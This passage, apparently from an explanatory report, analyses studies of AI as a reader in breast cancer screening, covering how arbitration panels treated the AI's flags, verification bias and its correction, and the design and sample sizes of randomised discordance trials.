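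The AI alone found four fewer cancers than the two radiologists. By subtraction, the AI and the radiologists both flagged 227 of the 269 cancers, only the radiologists flagged 23, and only the AI flagged 19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% fewer cancers than the radiologists found to 4% more. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 15%, so they would accept up to 15% fewer cancers as "no worse". They based the margin on the gap between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists in earlier research. Many women would not regard a loss of 15%, or about 37 of the 250 cancers the radiologists found, as equivalent, but the AI's result was well inside the margin.

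Pairing makes the interval much narrower. If the 250 and 246 cancers had come from two separate groups of women, the interval would have been more than three times as wide on a logarithmic scale. To match the paired trial's precision, the two groups would each have needed about 12 times as many women, or some 650,000 per group.

The table also gives the marginal value of each reader when added to the others:

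| Addition | Extra cancers | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist, added to the AI | 15 | 680 | 45 |
| Second radiologist, added to the AI and the first | 8 | 152 | 19 |
| AI, added to two radiologists | 19 | 68 | 3.6 |

The human readers found cancers that the AI missed, about 0.3 per 1,000 women for the first radiologist, but they also raised many false alarms. Dutch readers' behaviour, described earlier, implied that they would accept between 18 and 35 false alarms to find one more cancer. The first radiologist's ratio is above that range and the second's is just inside it. The order makes the first look worse, because every recall that both radiologists wanted and the AI didn't is attributed to the first. Together, the two added 23 cancers and 832 false alarms, or 36 false alarms per cancer. The AI might have found some of those 23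 cancers at a lower threshold, but the published results don't show how many false alarms that would have added.

But these figures cover only the human contribution to the first reading. "AI alone" in this trial still included a consensus discussion between two radiologists. Without that discussion, the hospital would have recalled all 3,162 women whom the AI flagged, or 5.7% of those screened. The radiologists recalled 861 of them, or 1.5% of those screened. Dismissing the other 2,301 flags was by far the largest visible effect of human judgement in the trial. How many cancers this missed is unknown, because the women who weren't recalled had no further tests.

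The radiologists in the consensus discussion also knew whether colleagues had flagged the woman, information they would not have if the AI were the only first reader. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists more likely to dismiss a case that only the AI had flagged. Without that information, they might have recalled more women and found more cancers, so the 861 recalls and 246 cancers are not firm predictions of how screening would perform with the AI as the only first reader.

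The trial took place at one hospital, with one AI and one make of mammography machine, and Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs. The trial also cannot compare interval cancers between the combinations, because a flag from any of the three readers sent a woman to the next stage, regardless of which combination the researchers later considered.

### An extra look at women whom two readers had cleared

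The Aberdeen study described earlier, called GEMINI, included 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. Routine reading found 106 cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 women (12.4% of those screened) whom the readers had decided not to recall. Panels of two or three senior readers then looked at these women's images again, with the AI's markings. De Vries and colleagues report that the panels recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer.

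That is one more cancer per 1,000 women, a 10% increase, with five recalls for each extra cancer. A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch, and 63% took no more than 30 seconds, including the reviews of three of the 11 cancers. Even if every review had taken the longest time in its recorded band, the 1,335 timed reviews would have taken about 18 hours in total. Every panel had three people, so that is at most five person-hours per extra cancer.

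The AI was not solely responsible for finding the 11 cancers. Four of the women had already been through arbitration, which had decided against recall. The panel members had at least five years' experience and were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones. Another review by such a panel might have found some of these cancers without an AI. Separating the AI's effect from the panel's would have required giving the same review to some women whom the AI had not flagged. The 10% gain also applies only to women whose images the AI could process, and it rejected about one in ten.

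Only this extra review took place in practice. The researchers also simulated other uses of the AI from the recorded decisions. One simulation dropped the second human reader whenever the first reader and the AI, set to a more sensitive threshold, both passed the mammogram. This would have cut human readings by 37% and recalls by 12% without losing any of the 106 cancers. In those cases, the second reader had added some recalls but no detected cancers. But with only 106 cancers in the study, the true loss could be as high as 3%.

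The study's main result combines this simulation with the live review. The combination would find 10% more cancers with almost the same number of recalls and 19% to 31% fewer human readings, depending on whether three people or one reviewed each extra flag. The simulation assumes that first readers would be just as careful if they knew that often no other person would read after them.

### Replacing a reader in old records

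Kelly and colleagues used a much larger set of records, covering 115,973 women from five NHS services, most of whom were screened in 2015 and 2016. They ran a Google AI on the old images and compared its decisions with those the readers had made at the time. Because they followed the women for 39 months, they could also count cancers the programme had missed.

The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% versus 95.2%). The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. The first reader and the AI would have missed 40 cancers that the two human readers had flagged, but they flagged 231 that the two humans had missed. The researchers classed most cancers in both groups as higher risk, meaning invasive cancer or high-grade DCIS (35 of the 40 and 215 of the 231).

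All 271 cancers were flagged before arbitration. The simulation therefore shows which cancers would reach the arbitrators, but not which patients they would recall, and arbitrators sometimes overrule correct AI flags, as in Warren and colleagues' study. The workload estimate does account for arbitration. Although 60% more mammograms would need it, total reading time would still fall by 32%.

The results also depend on the AI's threshold. In 2023 and 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently at two of the services, using thresholds chosen from the older data. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The mammography machines, the women's risk of cancer and the readers' habits had all changed since the older data was collected. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

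All three studies suggest that a second human reader adds less once an AI is also reading. In Stockholm, the second reader flagged 0.14 cancers per 1,000 women that neither the first reader nor the AI flagged, and in the English records the figure was 0.34. In Aberdeen, none of the 106 cancers depended on the second reader for detection when the first reader and the AI had both passed the mammogram. In the routine records without AI, the second reader alone had flagged between 0.5 and 0.8 per 1,000. The studies count cancers differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but one would expect the second reader to add less because the AI has already caught many of the cancers that a second person would catch.

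### Who gets the biopsy

In Stockholm, the AI alone found 19 cancers and the second radiologist alone found eight, a ratio of about two to one. In the English records, the ratio was almost six to one. The studies used different AIs and thresholds, but they also differed in how the researchers established who had cancer.

Suppose an AI examines old mammograms and flags a woman whom both readers had passed. She had no further tests because the readers' decision stood, so any cancer she had was found later or not at all. Unless the researchers wait long enough, they will count the AI's correct flag as a false alarm. A woman whom the readers flagged correctly probably had a biopsy within weeks. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, lists both problems among its limitations and notes that they may favour the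 human readers.

This is verification bias. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* (2013) describes the relevant type, differential verification bias, in which the screening result determines which participants get the definitive test and which get a weaker one. In breast screening, the weaker test is waiting to see whether a cancer appears.

Kelly and colleagues' data show how much follow-up can matter. Screening found 876 cancers, and the AI flagged 91.3% of them. If only those cancers counted, the programme's sensitivity would be 100% by definition, and the AI could at best match it. Follow-up added 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next screen. The AI had flagged a quarter of each group, about 280 women. These women account for much of its apparent advantage over the first reader, and a study that ended with the screening result would have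 counted them as false alarms.

Of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, only seven checked a cancer registry for women with negative screens. The other six counted only cancers found at screening. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study of 42,236 mammograms, including 580 with cancer after follow-up. Screening had found 291 of those cancers, so a count without follow-up would have left out about half.

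Long follow-up can unfairly favour the AI instead, because a flag on a harmless shadow counts as correct if an unrelated cancer develops later. Kelly and colleagues checked where the AI had placed its marks. For interval cancers it flagged, the mark was in the correct breast 88% of the time but on the cancer itself only 58% of the time. The readers probably got some undeserved credit too, but nobody can check this because they hadn't marked their suspicions digitally.

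Even a well-placed mark might not have led to a diagnosis, since the clinic could have found nothing at that stage. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study, therefore calculates sensitivity twice, first counting flagged interval cancers as found and then counting them as missed. The true sensitivity is expected to lie between the two results.

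ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI have less of this bias because people acted on the AI's flags at the time. Some bias remains because a woman had further tests only if a human panel agreed that she should. If the panels wrongly dismissed some of the AI's flags, both studies understate what the AI could have added. Neither study had interval cancer results when it was published.

### Checking a sample of the cases that nobody flagged

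Waiting isn't the only way to learn about cases on which both judges said no. Researchers can pick some of them at random, verify those thoroughly, and let each stand for the many they didn't check. This is the Begg-Greenes correction. It divides people into groups by their test results, and within each group it estimates

cases in the group = cases found × (people in the group / people verified).

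In the invented table above, suppose that neither the reader nor the AI flagged 9,200 of the 10,000 women. The researchers verify 460 of these, or one in 20, and find one cancer, which gives an estimate of 20 for x. The reader's sensitivity is then 50/85, or 59%, and the AI's is 55/85, or 65%. The ratio of the AI's sensitivity to the reader's is still 1.10.

Cervical screening has used this method because doctors can examine the cervix and take a biopsy fairly easily, even when nothing looks wrong. *The ATHENA human papillomavirus study* (Wright, Stoler and colleagues, 2012) describes an American trial in which women had a smear test and a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer. The researchers offered a closer examination to every woman with an abnormal smear, every woman aged 25 or over who tested positive for HPV, and 1,041 randomly chosen women who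 were negative on both tests. Except in a few urgent cases, neither the women nor the examining doctors knew the test results, so the doctors could not look harder at women who had tested positive.

Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST* reports that, among women aged 30 or over with normal smears whom doctors had examined, the HPV test detected 83.2% of the serious abnormalities. The correction lowered this figure to 34.5%. Only 895 of the randomly chosen women attended, and each represented about 37 others, so a few abnormalities among them implied many in the population.

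Bigras and de Marval (2005), in *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional*, applied the same correction in Switzerland and got a very different result. They biopsied 502 of the 12,508 women who were negative on both tests and found no serious abnormalities. Their corrected sensitivity for the HPV test was 97%.

The two populations differed, but a single case can also change estimates of this kind substantially. Each of the 502 Swiss women represented 25 women, so one abnormality among them would have cut the HPV test's sensitivity from 97% to about 78%. Finding none in 502 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 75 missed abnormalities among the 12,508 women, nearly as many as the 82 that the study found. Bigras and de Marval added two other studies, for a total of 1,926 such biopsies without a serious abnormality, which lowers the upper limit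 to about 0.16%, or 20 women.

A similar audit would be harder for mammograms. A doctor can't usefully biopsy a breast without a suspicious area to aim at, so the researchers would need to use another kind of scan or follow the women for a long time. If 3 in every 1,000 agreed negatives hid a cancer, they would have to check the results of about 5,000 women to estimate that rate to within half its value. Sampling more of the women whose AI scores fell just below the threshold would probably help, provided that the analysis used weights to correct for the oversampling.

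Sampling the women whom only the AI flagged would instead be more useful for estimating marginal value. Alonzo (2005), in *Verification bias‐corrected estimators of the relative true and false positive rates*, extends the correction to comparisons in which only some participants have had the definitive test. But weighting can't help if nobody in a group has had the test, as is the case for women flagged only by the AI in most studies of old records. Sending even a random tenth of these women for further tests at the time of screening would let researchers estimate how many had cancer, without assuming that the human panel was right to dismiss the rest.

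## What arbitration does with disagreements between AI and humans

Replacing the second human reader with an AI can look much more effective when researchers count cancers before arbitration than after it. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, the replacement raised detection by 18% to 20%. But people still have to settle the disagreements between the reader and the AI, and a simulation can't predict how they will do it. Warren and colleagues tested the same Google AI and had NHS readers arbitrate the cases. Before arbitration, the AI increased the number of flagged cancers by 17%, much as in the simulation. After arbitration, the gain was less than 3%.

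### The same women, arbitrated twice

The researchers drew 50,000 women, most of them screened in 2016, from the records of two London centres and followed them for 39 months. They excluded about 4,400, nearly all because the AI couldn't process their images. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 had cancer. The original screen found 352 of these cancers, another 136 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 235.

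Every woman appears in both arms of the study. The human arm uses the decisions that the first and second readers made at the time. The AI arm pairs the same first reader's decision with the AI's. Each centre kept its own arbitration rule. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while Centre 2 arbitrated every proposed recall. There were 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

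Working in pairs, twenty-two accredited readers settled these 8,732 cases. They looked at the mammogram and any earlier images, then at a transcript of the original readers' notes. In the AI arm they also saw boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score for how suspicious each area was. Their decisions affected no patients, which could have changed how they judged. The researchers also had them arbitrate the human arm again, instead of using the outcomes from 2016, so that both arms had the same artificial conditions.

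The table gives numbers of women, calculated from the published percentages. "Before" counts women flagged by at least one of the two judges, and "after" counts women recalled after arbitration.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
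| Cancer found at the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All women with cancer (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, at least twice the human arm's share. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 8.1% and raised the AI arm's specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. Arbitrators in the AI arm removed about 3,860 false recalls and dropped 117 women who had or would develop cancer, or 33 false recalls removed for each cancer dropped. In the human arm, they removed about 2,330 false recalls and dropped 56 such women, or 42 for each.

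The AI's lead over the second human reader shrank from 70 cancers to nine, with a 95% confidence interval from five fewer cancers than the human arm to 23 more. This met the study's non-inferiority margin of five percentage points, which allowed for 36 fewer cancers.

Final sensitivity was low in both arms, at 48.0% in the human arm and 49.2% in the AI arm, because the long follow-up includes cancers found after the original screen. A process that caught every cancer found at the original screen and none of the others would score 48.7%. Before arbitration, the human arm caught all 352 screen-detected cancers, but this is true by definition, since the NHS found them only because an original reader had flagged the woman.

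The new panels in the human arm, which used no AI, then dismissed 26 of those 352 women (7%), although the original process had recalled them and found their cancers. Different arbitrators can reach different decisions on the same case, so one panel's decision is a weak standard for judging whether the AI was right.

### What the people changed

The study was about replacing a second reader, but its figures also allow a rough estimate of what people added to the AI. The AI flagged about 437 of the women with cancer and 3,124 of those without. Human panels then dismissed some of these flags and recalled some women whom the first reader had flagged but the AI had passed.

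| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 437 | 3,124 |
| AI flags that panels dismissed | −93 | −2,307 |
| Women only the first reader flagged, recalled by panels | +12 | about +620 |
| Recalled in the end | 356 | about 1,440 |

Compared with following the AI in every case, human involvement prevented about 1,700 false alarms but missed 81 cancers, or about 21 false alarms prevented per cancer missed. The behaviour of Dutch readers, discussed earlier, implied that finding one more cancer is worth 18 to 35 false alarms. By that measure, human involvement had roughly no net effect or did some harm. The comparison favours the humans more if the clinic would have failed to find many of the 81 cancers, which is likely because all but seven came to light only after the screen.

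Nearly all the benefit came from dismissing flags. The first reader flagged 36 women with cancer whom the AI had not flagged, but panels recalled only 12 of them, along with about 620 healthy women, or roughly 50 false alarms per cancer.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI. Kelly and colleagues say they chose its threshold to favour sensitivity over specificity, knowing that arbitrators would filter the results. Anyone planning to use the AI without human review would choose a higher threshold. At that threshold the AI would raise fewer false alarms, so human review would have fewer to prevent.

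### The 93 dismissed cancers

Of the 93 cancers that the AI flagged and panels dismissed, 13 had been found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. Panels were good at recognising cancers that the original screen had found, dismissing only 4% of the AI's flags on them.

The arbitration panels did no better than chance at telling future cancers from harmless findings. They dismissed about 76% of the AI's flags on women whose cancer surfaced later, and 74% of its flags on women who stayed healthy. In the human arm, the dismissal rates were lower but also nearly equal, at 59% and 60%. All these totals include some women at Centre 1 who skipped arbitration because both judges had flagged them.

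The AI flagged 28% of the women whose cancer surfaced later and 7% of the healthy women, so its flags carried some information about later cancers. But the panels couldn't confirm that information by looking at the images, and arbitration discarded most of it.

Some of the AI's flags were right for the wrong reason. Expert readers who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was, or later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women.

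| Where the AI had drawn its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and also elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the panel was right that the marked area was harmless. A recall might still have helped, since clinic staff could have noticed the real tumour while investigating the wrong spot, but nobody could count on that. Some of these flags were probably due to chance, because the AI would have flagged about 26 of the 371 even if it had flagged future cancers only as often as it flagged healthy women.

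Warren and colleagues consider several reasons why panels dismissed the correctly placed marks. One is that arbitrators could compare the mammogram with earlier images, while the AI could not. A shadow that hasn't changed in three years is less likely to be cancer, and the readers knew that the AI had not made this comparison. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women but for only about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. Where they were available, readers reported that these images had changed their decision in 66% of the dismissed cancers, compared with 60% of arbitrated cases generally. (The paper's discussion section gives 71% for the dismissed cancers.)

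This is weak evidence that earlier images misled the panels. In Kelly and colleagues' data, which include both centres, 86% of women had been screened before, so the 75% is not unusually high. The arbitrated group is the unusual one, probably because readers flag so many women at their first screen. The gap between 66% and 60% is also small for a comparison involving about 70 women.

Surplus AI marks may also have led the panels to dismiss these women. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 AI boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and a reader who sees several wrong marks may stop taking the correct one seriously. But part of this difference comes from how the group was defined, because a woman whose cancer the AI missed could be included only if the AI had marked something else. The panels also dismissed 24 women in the group who had no surplus boxes.

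The readers did not trust the AI very much. Of the 21 who completed a survey at the end, 15 "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and only two chose either of the top two options or rejected it outright. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications (small, usually harmless calcium deposits), and twelve thought it was unreliable when earlier images existed. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. They trained with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision and the correct answer.

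Readers were also dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of the arbitrations in the AI arm overall. They had just rejected the AI's recommendation in all 93, so one would expect dissatisfaction whether or not they distrusted the AI in general.

### Were the arbitrators wrong?

In Google's own account of the study, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI on the 93 cancers, and call for work on building experts' trust. Each dismissal was a mistake in hindsight, but the panels had to decide without knowing which women would develop cancer.

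For every dismissed flag on a woman with cancer, they dismissed 25 on healthy women, so about 3.9% of the women whose AI flags they dismissed had or would develop cancer. Counting only the 48 women in whom the AI had marked a cancer correctly, the figure is 2%, with 49 other dismissals for each of them. Dutch readers seem to accept 18 to 35 false alarms per cancer, so the first ratio is within that range and the second is well above it. Recalling all these women would have been defensible if all 93 cancers could have been diagnosed at the time, but would have caused too many false alarms if only the correctly marked ones could.

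A Swiss study helps show how many interval cancers people could have seen. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, mixed 242 mammograms from women who went on to have interval cancers with 90 normal ones. Three experienced radiologists read them without knowing which were which, then discussed the suspicious ones. The published results cover the 119 women with interval cancers whose mammograms a commercial AI could also read. The radiologists would have investigated 37 of these women (31%) but not the other 82.

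The AI gave 30 of the 119 mammograms a score of at least 50 out of 100, and the radiologists wanted to investigate 19 of those 30. So when an AI gives a high score to a mammogram taken before an interval cancer is diagnosed, radiologists can often see something suspicious too, at least when they know the set contains many cancers. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, a 2025 American study, also found that another AI placed its marks more accurately on cancers that radiologists could see in hindsight than on cancers they couldn't.

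However, recalling a woman does not guarantee a diagnosis. The Swiss programme had already investigated 15 of the 37 women at the time of the original screen, some of them with biopsies, and had not found the cancer. If the London clinics had examined all 93 women, they would probably have sent some home without a diagnosis too.

Most of the individual dismissals therefore seem reasonable, but the dismissed women as a group were at clearly higher risk. Among women whose AI flags were dismissed, 3.9% had or developed cancer, around six times the rate of about 0.6% among women whom neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged. The panels could only recall a woman or send her away for three years, and neither choice suits a woman with a 4% risk and nothing convincing on her image. Warren and colleagues suggest an intermediate option, giving some women an earlier follow-up or another kind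 of scan.

### More arbitration, less reading

Replacing the second reader with the AI halved the number of initial readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The saving would be 46% in practice, because two people would still have to read the mammograms that the AI couldn't process. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, but the increase was very uneven.

| | Centre 1 (arbitrates disagreements) | Centre 2 (arbitrates every proposed recall) |
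|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |
| Final recall rate, human arm | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Final recall rate, AI arm | 3.7% | 4.2% |

Centre 1 started with few arbitrations because its two human readers seldom disagreed. According to Kelly and colleagues, second readers there could see the first reader's decision, and second readers who can see a recall tend to agree with it. Another reader's decision doesn't influence the AI's. At Centre 2, cases went to arbitration whether or not the readers agreed, so extra disagreement made less difference to the number of arbitrations.

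This probably also explains why the AI arm had fewer recalls at Centre 1 but not at Centre 2. In the human arm at Centre 1, about 750 women went straight to the clinic because both readers had flagged them. In the AI arm only about 360 did, and panels could clear the other flagged women. At Centre 2 panels reviewed every flag in both arms, and the final recall rates were nearly identical. Part of the AI's apparent benefit at Centre 1 may therefore come from arbitrating more cases, which the centre could have done without an AI.

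Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI saved 36% of reading time at Centre 1 and 44% at Centre 2, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single reading. But with the same assumption, the published counts give 33% and 34%, and about 31% overall once the women whom the AI couldn't process are included. That is close to the 32% in Kelly and colleagues' simulation. The saving is still large, and an arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading to cancel it. But some centres let radiographers do initial readings and not arbitrations, so the AI may save radiographers' time while adding work for the people who arbitrate, who may be scarcer.

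### How the Stockholm panels treated the AI's flags

The London arbitrators knew that their decisions would not affect anyone, but in ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial described earlier, the consensus discussions decided whether women were recalled. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues examined what happened to each kind of flag among 54,991 of the women in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*.

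| Who flagged the mammogram | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The panels recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, but the women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the panel usually recalled her, and 351 of the 360 women recalled this way did not have cancer.

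The same numbers could arise whether the panels trusted colleagues too much and the AI too little, or treated every flag alike. The first explanation is more obvious, and an accompanying editorial by Grimm (2025) is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*. To see how the second could also produce these numbers, suppose the panels recall any woman whose risk of cancer looks higher than 2%. If most of the AI's flags are plainly harmless and a few look alarming, the panels will recall few of these women and find cancer in many of those they recall. If most of the radiologists' flags are borderline, the panels will recall many women and find cancer in few. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the AI may have flagged signs that were "less obvious for a radiologist".

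The best test would be to see how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later developed cancer. If the panels dismissed the AI's flags too readily, cancer should be more common among the women flagged by the AI than among those flagged by a human. AuntMinnie reports that the Stockholm team planned to analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed.

The London data allow a rough version of this test. In the AI arm, cancer was present or developed later in 3.9% of the women whose AI flags the panels dismissed. For women whom only the first reader had flagged, the figure was about 1.5%. This is consistent with panels being harder on the AI. However, the first reader had shared some of the AI's dismissed flags, which would raise the 3.9%. Counting only the cancers whose location the AI had marked correctly reduces it to 2%, and nobody has made the same check for the human readers.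 The London panels may have been somewhat too sceptical of the AI, but probably by much less than the Stockholm recall rates suggest.

German panels were more willing to act on an AI's flags. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, subtracting the results of double reading from those of the full process leaves 861 women whom only the AI had flagged. The panels recalled 149 of them (17%) and found ten cancers. Their recall rate was nearly four times Stockholm's, but they found a similar number of cancers per 100 AI-only flags (1.2 compared with 1.0). The two studies used different AIs, and ten cancers is a small number, so this is only a hint that the Stockholm panels missed few cancers by recalling fewer women. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly, which raises the possibility of overdiagnosis.

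### Choosing which disagreements people see

In London, 93% of the cases that reached arbitration were in women without cancer. Panels that see this mix will dismiss most of the cases, including some that were correctly flagged. The AI's threshold largely determines the mix. Kelly and colleagues suggest that matching the threshold to the human readers' specificity would have reduced false positives while keeping detection competitive.

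A German programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* used a much more selective warning, which appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, when a radiologist was about to pass a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious. Of 2,233 warnings, 541 led to a recall and 204 to a cancer diagnosis, or about one cancer per 11 warnings, compared with one per 99 AI-only flags in Stockholm. The German figure doesn't show how many extra cancers were detected because of the warnings, since the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. It does show that radiologists can find far more cancers per warning when the warnings are fewer and better founded.

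The form of the AI's output might also matter. Warren and colleagues propose giving the AI access to earlier images, reducing its unnecessary marks, and showing readers what kind of abnormality it suspects and how confident it is. They also suggest telling readers afterwards which flags were right, so they can learn when to believe the AI. Confidence scores alone may have little effect, because the Stockholm panels could see the AI's score and still recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

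Another option is to bypass the panel in some disagreements and recall every woman whom the AI flags with high confidence. The panel could then no longer dismiss these flags when they are correct, but nobody would be able to stop the false alarms among them. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, quotes Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist and co-author of both London papers, who says the arbitration results will help the EDITH trial decide how to handle women whom the AI flags and a human reader would pass.

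## Trials that randomise only the disagreements

The London panels dismissed the AI's flags on 2,400 women, and 3.9% of those women had cancer or developed it later. Recalling them might have led to earlier diagnoses or mostly to false alarms. Follow-up can't show which, because the panels recalled none of them. A trial could, by randomly choosing which women to recall when a panel dismisses the AI's flag.

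In *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011) call this kind of study a randomised discordance trial. Researchers give everyone both tests and, where the results differ, randomly choose which result the doctors follow.

### Why ordinary trials struggle

An ordinary two-arm trial randomly assigns each person to one of two tests and compares the groups' outcomes. If the tests usually agree, most people would get the same care in either arm, so comparing their outcomes can't show which test is better. Chance variation in those outcomes can still hide a real effect.

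Suppose a trial has 5,000 people in each arm, and the two tests would disagree on 4% of them, or about 200 per arm. About half of the people do well overall. In disputed cases, following the better test raises the chance of doing well by 10 percentage points, so the arm that follows it has about 20 more good outcomes. Chance alone produces a typical difference (one standard deviation) of 50 between the arms, so the trial will probably miss the effect. If the researchers could compare just the 200 disputed cases in each arm, the gain would still be 20, but the typical chance difference would be only 10.

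More generally, let f be the share of cases in dispute and D the effect of following the better test in those cases. The effect across the whole population is then fD, here 0.4 percentage points. The number of people a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the trial. This gives:

- people in a two-arm trial: proportional to 1/(fD)²
- disputed cases in a discordance trial: proportional to 1/D²
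- people tested to find those disputed cases: proportional to 1/(fD²)

The discordance trial therefore needs about 1/f times fewer people, or 25 times fewer in this example. For a reviewer who changes 2% of an AI's decisions, it would need about 50 times fewer. The rule assumes that outcomes vary about as much in disputed cases as in the rest.

Nothing is lost by leaving out the agreed cases, because multiplying D by f recovers the effect on the whole population.

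### How the design developed

The idea goes back to *Randomised comparisons of medical tests* (Bossuyt, Lijmer and Mol, 2000). *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) summarises the argument that it is more efficient to give everyone both tests and randomise only those whose results conflict, because people with matching results contribute nothing to the comparison.

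About a decade later, Lu and Gatsonis (2012), in *Efficiency of study designs in diagnostic randomized clinical trials*, derived sample size formulas for the design and proved that it is more efficient than a two-arm trial, by an amount that depends on how often the tests disagree. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, found that it would have been nearly four times more efficient in one published example. Under the 1/f rule, tests that disagree on about a quarter of people would give a saving of that size.

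Hooper and colleagues also recommend randomising people before the tests, even though the assignment will make no difference for most of them. Doctors who have already seen two conflicting results may form a view about which is right and become unwilling to leave the choice to chance. Randomising first avoids this problem and lets researchers get consent and assign the person in one visit. It loses no precision if the analysis combines separate estimates of the quantities involved, as a decision analysis would, instead of simply comparing the arms.

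### A worked sample size

In *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of a hypothetical trial of two tests for blocked fallopian tubes, an ultrasound with foam and an X-ray with dye, in women who have had difficulty conceiving. A good outcome is a pregnancy within 12 months that leads to a live birth.

They assume that 20% of the women have a blockage. The foam test has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 94%, against 85% and 84% for the X-ray. A correct result raises the chance of a birth by 10 points, from 10% to 20% for women with a blockage and from 50% to 60% for the others. If the tests disagree as rarely as those accuracies allow, they disagree on 2% of women with a blockage and 10% of women without one:

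f = (0.2 × 0.02) + (0.8 × 0.10) = 0.084, or 8.4%.

Among these women, 58% would have a baby if doctors followed the foam test and 48% if they followed the X-ray. For a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²,

where a is 0.58, b is 0.48 and p is their average, 0.53. The answer is 390 per group, or 780 disputed cases. To find them, the researchers would have to test 780/0.084, or about 9,286 women.

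In a two-arm trial under the same assumptions, 51.3% of one arm and 50.4% of the other would have a baby. By the same formula, that trial would need about 111,000 women, 12 times as many, which matches 1/f. The difference in follow-up is far greater, because a discordance trial has to track only the 780 women with conflicting results.

The 8.4% is a best case, because it implies that the foam test is right every time the tests disagree. Elzner and colleagues also consider a higher rate, midway between this minimum and the rate expected if the tests erred independently, which is 14.6% in this example. The foam test would then be right in 79% of disagreements, and D would fall from 10 points to 5.7. A trial that randomises only the disagreements would need about 2,400 disputed cases from some 16,000 women, while the two-arm trial would stay the same size, because neither test's accuracy has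 changed. This design therefore needs more participants to compare two judges who often disagree, with each sometimes right, than to compare two with the same accuracies who disagree less.

Researchers rarely know these quantities in advance, so Elzner and colleagues propose recalculating the sample size partway through the trial from the success rate in both groups combined. This changes little in their example, where a true success rate of 70% instead of 53% would reduce the number of disputed cases needed by only 16%. It is also impractical when recruitment ends before outcomes are known, as it would in breast screening. But researchers would know the disagreement rate within weeks, and it directly affects how many women they need to recruit. If f were 5% rather than 8.4% and D were unchanged, finding 780 disputed cases would take 15,600 women.

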